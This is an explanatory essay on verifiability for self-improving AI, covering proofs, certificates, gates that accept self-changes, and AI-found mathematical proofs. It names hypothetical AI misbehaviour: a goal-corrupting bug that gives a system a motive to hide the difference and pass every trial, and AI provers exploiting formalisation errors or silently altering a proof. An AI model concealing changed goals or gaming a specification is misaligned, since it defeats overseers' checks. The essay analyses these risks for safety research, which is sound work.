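# Verifiability as a design requirement for self-improving AI

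## The requirement and the argument for it

A self-improving AI changes its own code, parameters or reasoning methods, or builds its successor, to perform better. Some researchers hold that such a system should act only on conclusions that rest on good grounds and that a checker, meaning the person or program that accepts or rejects them, can confirm. This requires the conclusions to be verifiable, which means that the checker can establish whether they are correct without trusting whatever produced them. These researchers apply the requirement even to choices deep inside the system's reasoning, such as which earlier case it takes as the model for a new one.

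Suppose a program repairs faulty code. For each fault, it tries candidate patches in a fixed order and sends each one to a test routine, which reports either that the patch is correct or an input on which it fails. The program then proposes changing itself to remember every failing input and skip any later candidate that fails on one of them. It argues that skipping these candidates loses nothing, because a patch that gives the wrong output on a known input cannot be correct. It adds that a similar change once sped up its scheduling routine.

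A checker could examine any of four things. The first is the answer, which the checker could test by running a patch from the revised program against what the repaired code is supposed to do. The second is the stated reason, where the checker could test whether each step follows. The third is the process that produced the proposal, since the program may have tried two hundred random edits to itself and composed the reason afterwards. The fourth is the resulting system, where the checker could test whether the revised program still finds every patch the old one found and whether the edit affected anything else.

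Passing one of these checks does not mean passing the others. A correct patch today does not guarantee a correct patch tomorrow. The reasoning about skipping may be valid even if the new code implements it incorrectly. The argument does not depend on the remark about scheduling, though that remark may well be what led the program to look in this direction. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) built a repair program much like this one and proved that the skipping rule never discards a correct patch, provided that every failing input the test routine returns is genuine. The proof confirms the steps of the argument, but it does not show how the program came to the idea.

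### Checkable, justified, explained

People who demand verifiability tend to demand justification and explanation too. A justification is the grounds that make it reasonable to accept a conclusion, whether or not a checker can inspect them. An explanation is an account a person can follow of why the conclusion holds or how the system reached it. A conclusion can be verifiable, justified or explained without being either of the other two.

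A claim can be checkable, justified or explained without having either of the other two properties. If a program that draws numbers at random prints the claim that 83 divides 8,051, the claim comes with no justification or explanation, but anyone can check it by doing the division, which gives 97. A technician who reads a well-calibrated gauge at noon and writes nothing down has a justified belief that the pressure was four bar, but by evening nobody else can check it, and the belief doesn't explain why the pressure was four bar. The repair program might report that it picked a patch because the patch resembled one that had worked last month, when it actually picked the patch at random and the log is gone. That explanation is easy to follow, but it gives no ground for thinking the patch correct, and nobody can now find out whether it is true.

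Dividing 8,051 by 83 leaves no remainder, which justifies the claim that 83 is a factor, although there were no grounds for the claim before the division. An easy check can thus supply a justification that the source of a claim never had, and this is most of the appeal of checkability for people who distrust the source. *Certificates in AI* (Barrett, Henzinger and Seshia, 2026) proposes building learning systems around this idea, so that a system delivers its result together with a certificate, which is extra data that lets a checker confirm the answer. For example, the number 83 is a certificate for the claim that 8,051 is not prime.

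Many claims can't be checked, or take a great deal of time or effort to check. Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a new diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a few seconds to propose and years to test on a general population. Fact-checking an essay can also take longer than writing it. Checkability therefore comes in degrees, and a requirement that a self-improving AI reach only checkable conclusions has to specify roughly how much checking people are willing to do.

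### Finding an idea and justifying it

In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which is how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which is how well supported the idea is once someone sets it out with its evidence. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake seizing its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it predicted the right number of distinct compounds when other atoms replace benzene's hydrogens.

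Many AI systems find results in ways that, like Kekulé's dream of a snake, don't guarantee the results are correct. Heuristic search follows rules of thumb that often help but can fail. Sampling-based search uses random choices to decide which candidates to try. Copycat, a program that finds analogies between strings of letters, does some of both. On Reichenbach's view, a conclusion is justified if it passes an independent check, however it was found. If justification depended on how the conclusion was found, none of these systems could meet the requirement, because a random choice is not a reason to believe a result.

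Lu gives an unusually clear example of a search method changing the number of calls to a checker without affecting which answers a correct checker would accept. The programs under repair are small trees of AND, OR and XOR operations on eight inputs, and the checker compares a candidate's output with the complete table of right answers. Lu ran each of 2,187 repair tasks under sixteen different orderings of the candidates. Trying candidates blindly took an average of 1,094 calls to the checker, while skipping candidates that failed on a remembered input took 10.42. Both methods solved every task and, given the same ordering, found the same patch. These figures count only calls to the checker, and skipping candidates takes some additional work.

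When the check is a test that a bad candidate might pass by luck, the strength of a pass as evidence depends on how many candidates the system tried, which is a fact about discovery. If a system tries a thousand worthless changes to itself, each with a one per cent chance of passing, about ten will pass. Lu therefore treats choosing a successor by its score as a separate problem, with separate conditions on the evidence.

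A gate is the procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed self-change. A gate or checker is sound if it never accepts anything wrong, and complete if it never rejects anything right. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) calls a sound gate reliable, meaning it never accepts a change that fails to improve the system, and a complete gate non-conservative, meaning it never rejects or misses an available improvement. Either property is easy to get alone, because a gate can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

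In these definitions, an answer is right or wrong relative to a specification, the precise statement of what the checker checks. In Lu's formal version, soundness means that whenever the rules admit a record and the checker accepts it, the answer stands in the specified relation to the task. The definition doesn't require that relation to be the one anybody wanted. Often the specification is only a proxy score, a measurable quantity used in place of the real goal, such as the number of tests passed in place of the quality of a program. A gate can be sound with respect to the proxy and still let through a change that its owners would have hated.

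The specification therefore belongs to what computer scientists call the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a check to mean anything. The trusted base also includes the checker's code and, if the check is a proof, the axioms. For the factor of 8,051, it is little more than careful arithmetic. For a self-improving AI it is larger, and a change the AI proposes to itself may alter the trusted base, a problem that ordinary software mostly doesn't have.

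### The argument from repeated change

People rely on many conclusions that they could never defend step by step. The best-known argument for holding a self-improving AI to a stricter standard comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (SI), now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and is based on how often such an AI would change itself. In his 2008 blog post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he asked for an AI that makes no change which might alter its values, with a guarantee strong enough to last through a billion consecutive self-modifications. Testing, he wrote, cannot guarantee that the AI has the right values. The post listed his positions without the arguments for them, but he gave one of the arguments in a 2013 comment on *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, an essay by Joshua Fox with Kaj Sotala.

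Let *p* be the chance that a single change corrupts the system's goals, given that all the earlier changes went well. The chance that *n* changes in a row go well is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−*np*) for small *p*. If *p* is one in a billion and *n* is a billion, then *np* is 1, so the chance of no failures is e⁻¹, or about 37%, and the chance of at least one is about 63%. To keep the total risk over a billion changes below 1%, *np* has to stay below about 0.01, so *p* has to stay below about 10⁻¹¹. A one-in-a-million chance of failure per change would be excellent by the standards of most engineering, but a system with that failure rate reaches even odds of corruption after about 693,000 changes and has almost no chance of completing a billion without corruption.

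Yudkowsky gave no figure for *p*. He wrote that any conditionally independent chance of failure will add up to near certainty over a billion changes. Taken literally, this is too strong, because a chance of 10⁻¹² per change adds up to only 0.1%. But nobody could establish a rate that low by testing alone. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below even 10⁻¹¹ would take about 300 billion trials without a failure, which is why the argument leads towards proof.

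If a system adopts a change only after proving, from a fixed set of axioms, that the change preserves its goals, then a billion changes require a billion proofs. All of the resulting theorems are true if the axioms are true and the proof checker works. Someone who is 99% confident in the axioms and the checker can therefore be as confident after the billionth change as after the first. If each change instead carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one failure would exceed 50% by the sixty-ninth change. But if an axiom is false, the error can affect every proof that relies on it, and contradictory axioms can be used to prove anything, including that a ruinous change is harmless. The remaining risk is thus concentrated in the axioms and the checker, and the system takes it once instead of a billion times. Gödel machines, which rewrite themselves only after proving that the rewrite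 is beneficial, and the later "tiling agents" work on chains of successors both start from this idea.

Hardware is the obvious source of failure, because each of the billion checks is a new chance for a stray particle to flip a bit. Yudkowsky's comment relies on computer chips being highly deterministic, and redundancy can make them more so. If three machines check every proof, each errs independently one time in a million, and the system proceeds only when all three accept, a bad proof is accepted about once in 10¹⁸ checks.

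The other limit is on what the theorems cover. In Yudkowsky's 2008 post, the guarantee covers the criterion by which the AI searches for actions, but not the external consequences. Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains why that restriction matters. An agent that proves things about its environment must first assume prior probabilities over the environments it might be in and over how reliable its memory is. Hibbard calls these assumptions arbitrary and concludes that the agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than another agent's statistical calculations. This seems right for claims about the world, but it is a much weaker objection to a theorem that one piece of code selects actions by the same rule as another. The argument from repeated change needs theorems of this second kind.

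The total risk could also stay limited without proof if the chance of failure fell quickly enough from one change to the next. The calculation assumes that this chance stays the same. If it were 1%, then 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on, the total would be just over 1.1% however long the series continued. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) bases its definition of a safe gate on this observation. The chances of accepting a dangerous change, added up over all steps, must have a finite sum, and the gate must keep accepting enough good changes for improvement to continue. Meeting this definition would require some way to keep reducing the risk quickly enough.

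The calculation also assumes that a failure persists, whereas an ordinary bug in version four may be gone by version ten. Yudkowsky explains in the 2008 post why he expects persistence. He describes an AI that improves itself haphazardly, lets its values drift, and then becomes capable enough to guarantee its further changes. At that point it preserves whatever values it has ended up with, and it can't recognise the error because it judges by those same values.

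### Sutton's reason

Richard Sutton (2001), one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from reward, made a similar demand, but his concern was maintenance rather than catastrophe. He argued that an AI has to make sure its own knowledge is correct if its designers are not to carry that burden. His verification principle is that an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it has its own way of checking it. Otherwise, people must find and fix the errors, and the system can't grow beyond what they can supervise.

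Sutton thought this requirement was very demanding, because knowledge is much easier to state than to verify. "I can get to the lunchroom by going down one floor" is one short sentence, but to verify it, a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, going down them, coping with a closed stairwell and recognising a lunchroom. Even these routines are not enough, because a robot can have a complete procedure for reaching the lunchroom but no way to determine whether it got there. Sutton complained that the robots of the time had this kind of problem. If a robot labelled something a doorway and then could not pass through it, it did not record the failure or use it to improve its next labelling.

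His remedy is to attach a test to the procedure. A chair detector alone still depends on people to say which things are chairs. A robot that also has a routine for trying to sit and a way to measure whether it succeeded can correct its own detector of things to sit on. Such a test checks only the level it is attached to. The chess computer Deep Blue tested its choice of move by searching through the continuations, but it did not test the scoring function it applied at the end of each line, which its designers had tuned.

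Sutton restated the view in 2026, in a talk covered by The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. He said discovery requires producing varied options, evaluating them and keeping the ones that work. Language and image models produce plenty of variation, but without evaluation a good new idea is lost because nothing in the system identifies it as good. He counted AlphaProof, which finds formally checkable proofs, and Claude Code, whose programs run or fail, among the systems that include evaluation. According to The Decoder, it is still unclear how far this approach extends beyond games, programming and other clearly testable work.

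Sutton's and Yudkowsky's standards differ in practice, though they can sound alike. Sutton lets a robot be wrong about chairs many times as long as it notices its mistakes, while Yudkowsky's argument doesn't allow even one uncorrected error in the goals. They also differ on what should do the checking. Sutton wants the AI to verify its own conclusions, whereas verifiability as defined above requires a check that does not rely on the system that produced the conclusion. A robot that grades its own attempts at sitting with its own sensors meets Sutton's standard, but whether anyone else should accept the result depends on whether they have an independent reason to trust the sensors and the grading.

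### Objections

Fox and Sotala wrote their essay against the Singularity Institute's plan as they understood it, which was to perfect a theory of safe AI and then build the AI before anyone else did. They expected teams willing to use whatever worked to win the race. The designs then in view, such as OpenCog, were big, untidy systems whose many parts might interact in unforeseen ways, and Fox and Sotala argued that only imperfect, practical safeguards would fit such systems. They thought even a design with a proof behind it would need the same safeguards, because the theorem might be mistaken and the working program would be full of compromises that the theorem did not cover.

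They would prefer a 40% chance of achieving a 40% promise of complete safety, which multiplies out to 16%, to a 10% chance of achieving complete safety itself. They made an exception for the case where an explosive rise in capability was certain to follow soon after the first general AI. The pure theory might then be the only thing worth trying, however poor its prospects.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody was offering complete safety, and that his method was meant to get the chance of failure below 100%. He disputed the 40% chance of success. He argued that someone content with a rough safeguard will never study the problem closely enough to notice that the risk recurs each time the AI modifies itself, and that the true chance of failure is near 100%, not the 60% they had estimated. He advised choosing a subproblem small enough that one could solve it and know that one had. When other commenters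 proposed layers of defence, with triggers that halt the AI if it strays, he accepted these as fallbacks that might reveal a failing approach in time to abandon it, but he thought it suicidal to repair the fault and carry on. He added that a trigger has to survive the AI's changes to itself, so the AI must have goals under which being halted and examined is the better outcome, and he called this a hard open problem.

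The reply works well against the 40% if the risk recurs and doesn't fade. It doesn't solve the problem of the race, because a proof protects nobody from a system that was finished before it. It also doesn't rule out a mistaken theorem. That possibility is part of the trusted base, and as Fox and Sotala said, adding a different kind of check alongside the proof is a reasonable response.

In *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that the relevant number of changes is in the tens and that talk of billions is misleading. Ten improvements of 30% each multiply a system's efficiency more than thirteenfold, by which time the original work is obsolete. Developers can save up small changes and release them in batches, with a loss of speed that he estimates at less than 25%. He adds that a large change isn't bound to fail just because it can be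 described as many small ones, and that related changes tend to fail together.

Over ten changes, a total risk of 1% allows a risk of about one in a thousand per change. About 3,000 clean trials would support that figure, compared with the 300 billion needed for a billion changes at the same level of confidence.

Christiano also doubts that there is a separate problem here. An AI that shared our values and estimated things as well as we do would treat the value of a successor as one more quantity to estimate, and would weigh reliability against speed about as well as we would. If making successors reliable turns out to be hard, people can hand that work to the AI later. He considers the objection that careful developers would then fall behind careless ones. He replies that this depends on how much it helps to do the work early, and he guesses that it doesn't help much.

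This argument starts from an AI that already shares our values, and it is persuasive for someone who has one. But the requirement of an independent check was meant for someone who is unsure whether the present version has the right values, and who cannot resolve that doubt by asking that version to vouch for the next one. Christiano points out that earlier versions can watch their successors at work, and he thinks it unlikely that one unforeseen situation would defeat several supervising systems at once. This assumes that the supervisors fail independently, while his point about related changes assumes that failures occur together. Both may be true, but supervisors that come from the same training could easily miss the same problems.

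The 3,000 trials also have a weakness. The bug Christiano fears most would make a program pursue a slightly different goal while behaving almost exactly as intended, and would give it a motive to hide the difference. He expects errors that specific to be much easier to avoid than bugs in general. If he is wrong, a system with this bug could pass every trial.

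## Searching by guesswork and checking the answer exactly

Trials can miss a subtle fault because each trial covers only one situation. Some conclusions allow a stricter check because they come with a certificate that proves them. The checker can examine the certificate without knowing where it came from, so a search that relies on chance can serve as well as any other.

### A factor from a random-looking walk

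Pollard's rho method, which John Pollard invented in 1975, finds a factor of a large number much faster than drawing numbers at random, though it still relies on something like luck. To factor 8,051, it starts from 2 and repeatedly squares the current number, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 8,051. This produces 2, 5, 26, 677, 7,474, 2,839, 871 and so on. The rule determines every number, but they vary much as random ones would. The method tracks two positions in the sequence, one advancing a single place at a time and the other advancing two. After each move, it computes the largest number that divides both 8,051 and the difference between the numbers at the two positions.

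After one move the numbers are 5 and 26, and after two they are 26 and 7,474. Both times, the largest common divisor of their difference and 8,051 is 1. After three moves the numbers are 677 and 871, which differ by 194, and the largest common divisor of 194 and 8,051 is 97. One multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051, confirms the result.

The method works because the remainders after division by 97 start repeating much sooner than the sequence itself. They run 2, 5, 26, 95, 5, 26, 95 and so on. After three moves both positions have the remainder 95, so their difference is a multiple of 97, even though nobody knew beforehand to look for 97. If the remainders behaved like random draws, the first repeat would typically come after roughly as many steps as the square root of the hidden factor, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday.

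Nobody has rigorously proved that the remainders behave like random draws, so the method's speed is a well-supported guess. Some runs also fail, and the user then has to try another starting number. Neither weakness makes the factors it finds less reliable. In 1980 the method split 2²⁵⁶ + 1, a 78-digit number, into two factors in two hours on a UNIVAC computer. Anyone can check that result by multiplying the factors, without trusting the computer or the theory.

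The main argument for letting a self-improving AI guess is that a certificate makes a conclusion verifiable whatever its source. If candidates can pass a test by luck, a longer search lets through more worthless ones. An exact test lets none through, however many guesses the AI makes, so bad guesses only waste time.

The argument applies only to what the certificate proves. Multiplying 83 by 97 proves that 8,051 has factors, but not that 83 and 97 are prime. On 8,053, which is prime, the method would fail from every starting number, but no number of failures would prove that 8,053 has no factors. Proving that a number is prime takes a different method, though randomised tests such as Miller–Rabin can give an answer quickly with a small chance of error.

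### "There is one" and "there is none"

The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether one can colour all the whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

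The whole numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured with two colours so that no Pythagorean triple (a² + b² = c²) has a single colour. One such colouring is enough to prove this, and a program can check every triple in it within a second. Once 7,825 is included, the claim is that every one of the 2⁷⁸²⁵ possible colourings contains a triple of a single colour. Heule and his co-authors' proof of that claim took up almost 200 terabytes.

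They found this proof with a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions. Each number has a variable for its colour, and each triple has two conditions, which require at least one red number and at least one blue number. The program first split the problem into a million cases, using rules of thumb to choose which number to colour next, then solved them one by one. With the default rules, this would have taken roughly 300,000 processor hours. Heule cut that to 35,000, or about two days on 800 processor cores, by adjusting the constants in the rules by hand. He didn't have to justify the new constants, because the proof doesn't depend on them.

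The failure at 7,825 also has a short explanation. Swapping red and blue makes no difference, so the solver could fix the colour of one number, and it fixed 2,520. Then, in every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, 5,180 and 5,865 share one colour while 625 and 7,800 share the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so no colour is left for 7,825. A person can follow this argument in a minute, but it relies on a claim about every valid colouring of the first 7,824 numbers, and nobody has a short proof of that claim.

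Computer scientists describe the contrast with two classes of yes-or-no questions. A question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate of moderate length that a program can check in moderate time, and in co-NP if every "no" has one. "Moderate" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The question of whether a list of conditions has a solution is in NP, because the solution is the certificate. If it were also in co-NP, the two classes would be identical. Most researchers believe that the classes differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, then in any proof system, some lists of conditions that have no solution also have no proof of moderate length showing this.

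This concerns how proofs grow over a family of questions, so it doesn't follow that the case of 7,825 needs 200 terabytes. Heule and his co-authors leave open whether a proof that people could read exists. They also consider the possibility that the same kind of limit exists for every number of colours, but that each case has only giant proofs of this sort. The general statement might then be true but impossible to prove from the present foundations of mathematics.

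Some claims that something does not exist do have short certificates. Pollard's method gives 97 as the largest number that divides both 194 and 8,051. The equation 8,051 − 41 × 194 = 97 proves that no larger one exists, because any number that divides both 8,051 and 194 must also divide 97. Or suppose a host wants to split guests between two rooms so that no two enemies share a room. If this is impossible, an odd number of the guests can always be arranged in a ring so that each is an enemy of the next. The ring proves the impossibility because the rooms would have to alternate around it, which can't happen with an odd number of guests. The colouring problem differs mainly in that its conditions link three numbers instead of two guests, and nobody knows a kind of certificate for conditions on triples that is always short.

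The 200-terabyte proof was too large to share, and compression only reduced it to 14 terabytes. So Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file that lists the cases, which a solver can use to regenerate the full proof in about 13,000 processor hours. Checking the proof takes another 16,000, so confirming the result from the file takes about 29,000 hours, compared with 35,000 to find it. Interactive proofs, in which the checker questions the prover, are one way to avoid reading all of such a long proof.

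Wei gives the example of a bison-and-broccoli diet, which is far easier to propose than to test, but he is mainly interested in tasks that are easier to check than to do. A sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind Instagram, but any user can see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers lies in between, because checking the sum takes as long as computing it. Wei notes that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a good set of test cases, can make checking easier.

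From this he concludes that the ease of training an AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. The best tasks for training have an agreed standard of success and a check that takes seconds, runs on many answers at once, tracks quality closely and gives a graded score.

However, how easy it is to check an answer depends on the exact claim as well as the task. A check that takes one second for 7,824 takes thousands of processor hours for 7,825. Some of Wei's own examples also become harder to check when the claim changes. It is easy to check that a sudoku grid is correct, but showing that the puzzle has no other solution takes a separate check. A user can see that a site works, but she can't see whether some request would expose her messages to a stranger. Wei also gives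 an example of a well-suited problem of the kind that AlphaEvolve, Google's guess-and-check system, works on, which is to find the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven hexagons of side one. A drawing can prove that the eleven fit, but not that a smaller hexagon couldn't hold them.

Many of the claims that people would want a self-improving AI to establish about a change are that something doesn't exist, such as an input that makes the new version give a wrong answer or a situation that leads it to abandon its goals. A lucky guess can find a counterexample to such a claim, but it can't by itself show that there are none.

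### What remains in the trusted base

A certifying algorithm delivers a certificate with every answer, whether the answer is "yes" or "no". A program that splits guests between two rooms to keep enemies apart would deliver either the room assignment or an odd ring of enemies. A reader can then ignore the program's code, because the trusted base consists only of the short routine that checks the certificate, the theorem that an odd ring makes the split impossible, and the list of enemies. If the host left someone off the list, the certificate will still be valid, but enemies may end up in the same room.

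SAT solvers do something similar by logging their proofs. Suppose the conditions are "*a* or *b*", "*a* or not *b*", "not *a* or *c*" and "not *a* or not *c*". The solver's log could have two lines, the first of which adds the condition "*a*". To check this line, the checker sets *a* to false. The first condition then forces *b* to be true and the second forces it to be false, so *a* has to be true. The second line records a contradiction, which the checker confirms because, with *a* true, the last two conditions force *c* to be both true and false. The check doesn't depend on why the solver tried *a* first. The format that Heule and his co-authors used also allows steps that discard some solutions, as long as at least one remains if there were any. Fixing the colour of 2,520 is a step of this kind.

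Here the trusted base includes the checker and the program that translated the original question into conditions. The translation program was only 19 lines of C, short enough for a person to verify by reading. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) used a checker that had itself been formally proved correct. Solving the problem again took 508 processor days, converting the proof into a more detailed format took 871, and checking it took 2,608, about five times as long as solving. The converted proof filled 389 terabytes. The checker's formal proof didn't cover the translation of the question into conditions, so the result still depended on that translation being correct.

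Proof assistants extend the approach to mathematics in general. In Lean, one of the most widely used, a person states a theorem in a formal language and may build the proof with any tools available, including language models. The result must be a complete proof in elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against fixed rules. A faulty tool can waste time, but a correct kernel will reject any false step. People still have to trust the kernel, the axioms and the computer, and they have to make sure that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain "sorry", the keyword that makes Lean accept a step without proof. They also have to trust the definitions and the statement of the theorem. New problems in Lean's own public benchmark therefore go through careful review, while a program verifies the solutions automatically.

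George Necula and Peter Lee devised proof-carrying code in the 1990s for computers (hosts) that have to run programs from strangers. The host's owner sets a safety policy, for example that a program may use only the memory assigned to it. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The host works out from the program itself what must be true for it to obey the policy, then checks that the proof establishes this. If someone alters the program in transit, the proof will normally fail, and if it still passes, the altered program also obeys the policy. The owner has to trust the policy, the routine that derives the statement to be proved, the proof checker and the model of the processor, but not the supplier or the supplier's compiler.

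A self-improving AI could submit its revisions as proof-carrying code, and proposals to accept self-changes only with a proof resemble this approach. Such code takes little computation to check, partly because the usual policies require only basic properties, such as staying within the program's own memory. A program that meets them can still be useless or harmful in other ways.

### Proofs found by AI systems

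AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, combines a neural network that proposes proof steps with Lean, which rejects the steps that don't follow. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the six problems, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. A year later, The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that an experimental OpenAI language model had written its proofs in ordinary prose instead, and that three former medallists had given them 35 points out of 42. That score depended on the graders' judgment. The mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that human grading could keep up with the training of such models: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those."

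A system with an exact checker can fail most of the time and still be useful. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* (2026) tested whether language models that write Lean proofs could solve open problems. The best system settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem, and proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences. A simple loop, in which a model wrote a proof and Lean checked it, also solved the nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. In the terms used for gates, this procedure is sound but very far from complete. The failures on the other 344 Erdős problems cost money but did not lead anyone to accept a false theorem.

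In OpenAI's recent releases, mathematical results have arrived faster than they have been formally verified. OpenAI wrote in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) that its staff had helped formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), these came from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems, and about 42% of the main results had a Lean version.

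Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated one paper's argument and affected two related papers, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, and the company revised 14 others. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still put the formalised share at about 42%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was concerned about the majority that had no Lean proof.

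Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. These failures matter when people have to judge a paper by reading it, though not when a theorem has a Lean proof. A model that attempts thousands of problems may produce some convincing arguments that are wrong, and the number published depends on how well the company filtered them.

A certificate also doesn't confirm where a result came from. The same Lean proof would pass whether one agent or a hundred people wrote it. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advised readers to treat that claim as unverified until others could run the model.

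### A correct proof of the wrong statement

In November 2025 Aristotle, Harmonic's proof-finding system, produced a Lean proof for number 124 on a well-known list of Erdős's problems. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat site, the mathematician and prominent Lean user Kevin Buzzard replied to Nguyễn (2025) that someone who knew the problem should first confirm that the formal statement was the right one. Erdős had stated the problem in three papers but left out a key hypothesis in two of them, which made the problem a consequence of a known result. Aristotle had solved this easier version within hours, with a valid proof.

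The error can also enter during translation. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0, because subtraction has to return a natural number and none are negative. A formula copied from a paper without allowing for this may mean something its author never intended. The mathematician John Baez reported that on another Erdős problem, number 480, Aristotle found a trivial proof by exploiting an error in the formalisation. Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving* reports that on a third, number 367, Boris Alexeev wrote the final formal statement by hand to guard against such errors, while Aristotle completed the formalisation.

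This gap between the statement someone checked and the one people meant is the specification gap. It also weakens the argument that it doesn't matter where an answer came from. A mathematician who saw that a slip had made a problem trivial would normally report the slip. A search program stops at the first answer the checker accepts, and a more powerful search is more likely to find any flaw in the specification. An exact check rejects wrong answers to the question as written, but improving the search can make a badly written question more dangerous.

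A formal proof can also differ from the paper it is supposed to confirm. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. OpenAI said it took 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another. The closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5, so it is weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

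They do not claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the theorem has a certificate, but a referee still needs to check the written argument, which is what other mathematicians would learn from.

Bastounis and colleagues give a small example of how easily this happens. They gave a chatbot a wrong proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative for *x* ≥ −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The proof used the factors (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of the correct (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The chatbot corrected the factors without saying so and returned a valid Lean proof. Translating a research paper into Lean could repair a sign error in the same way, and the theorem would then be certified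 even though the paper still contained the error.

They also argue that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, even harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem that no program can solve in every case. This result covers every possible text, so it rules out a perfect automatic translator, but two experts can still compare one page of definitions with its Lean version. Most theorems have statements far shorter than their proofs, so human effort is most useful in this comparison.

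### Finding answers faster and accepting more of them

A system that scores higher after modifying itself may be finding sooner what its checker would always have accepted, or it may be submitting answers that the old rules excluded. Lu distinguishes these cases by the set of tasks instead of the score. The system's native reach is the set of tasks for which it has an acceptable answer under its default permissions. Its closure frontier is the set of tasks for which it has one under any permissions that its rules allow. Both depend on whether an acceptable answer exists, not on how soon the system finds it.

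Lu's experiment with repair programs separates the two. Each program is a tree that combines four or eight inputs in pairs, with an AND, OR or XOR operation at each node. Every node starts as AND. Under narrow permissions the repairer may change only the nodes next to the inputs, and under wide permissions it may change any node. Across the four combinations of input size and permissions, the permitted programs can compute 2,304 functions. Lu used each function as a target under sixteen orderings of the candidates, which gave 36,864 pairs of runs. Each pair consists of one blind search and one that stores counterexamples.

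| Inputs | Joints open to change | Tasks with an acceptable answer | Mean checker calls, blind | Mean checker calls, with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | next to inputs | 9 | 5.00 | 2.94 |
| 4 | all | 27 | 14.00 | 4.27 |
| 8 | next to inputs | 81 | 41.00 | 5.56 |
| 8 | all | 2,187 | 1,094.00 | 10.42 |

Remembering counterexamples reduced the number of calls in every setting but did not change the third column. Only wider permissions increased the number of tasks. They also made the search longer, so a system with a fixed budget could do worse after gaining them.

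Lu also proved that programs with the wide permissions can compute a function that programs with the narrow permissions cannot. The function outputs 1 when every input in the first half is 1 or every input in the second half is 1. A program can compute it by setting the top joint to OR and all the others to AND, but the narrow permissions require the top joint to stay AND. Suppose the first half of the inputs is all 1s and the second half is all 0s. The correct output is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all give 0 when their inputs are 0, so the second half of the tree gives 0, and the AND at the top outputs 0. No search method can find a narrow-permission program for this function, because none exists.

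A more general theorem shows what any such expansion has to change. Suppose that, by default, the new system submits only records that the old rules could have permitted, and that on any given record its checker accepts no task that the old checker would have rejected. Then the new system has no acceptable answer for any task outside the old frontier, whatever its scores. Moving a restriction from the submission stage to the final check, or back, is not an expansion, because the same answers get through. The theorem is elementary, as Lu says, but useful for judging self-changes. If a change affects only the search and the checker is sound, people need no new reason to trust the accepted answers. A change to the permissions or the checker may need a new argument that the additional answers it allows are correct.

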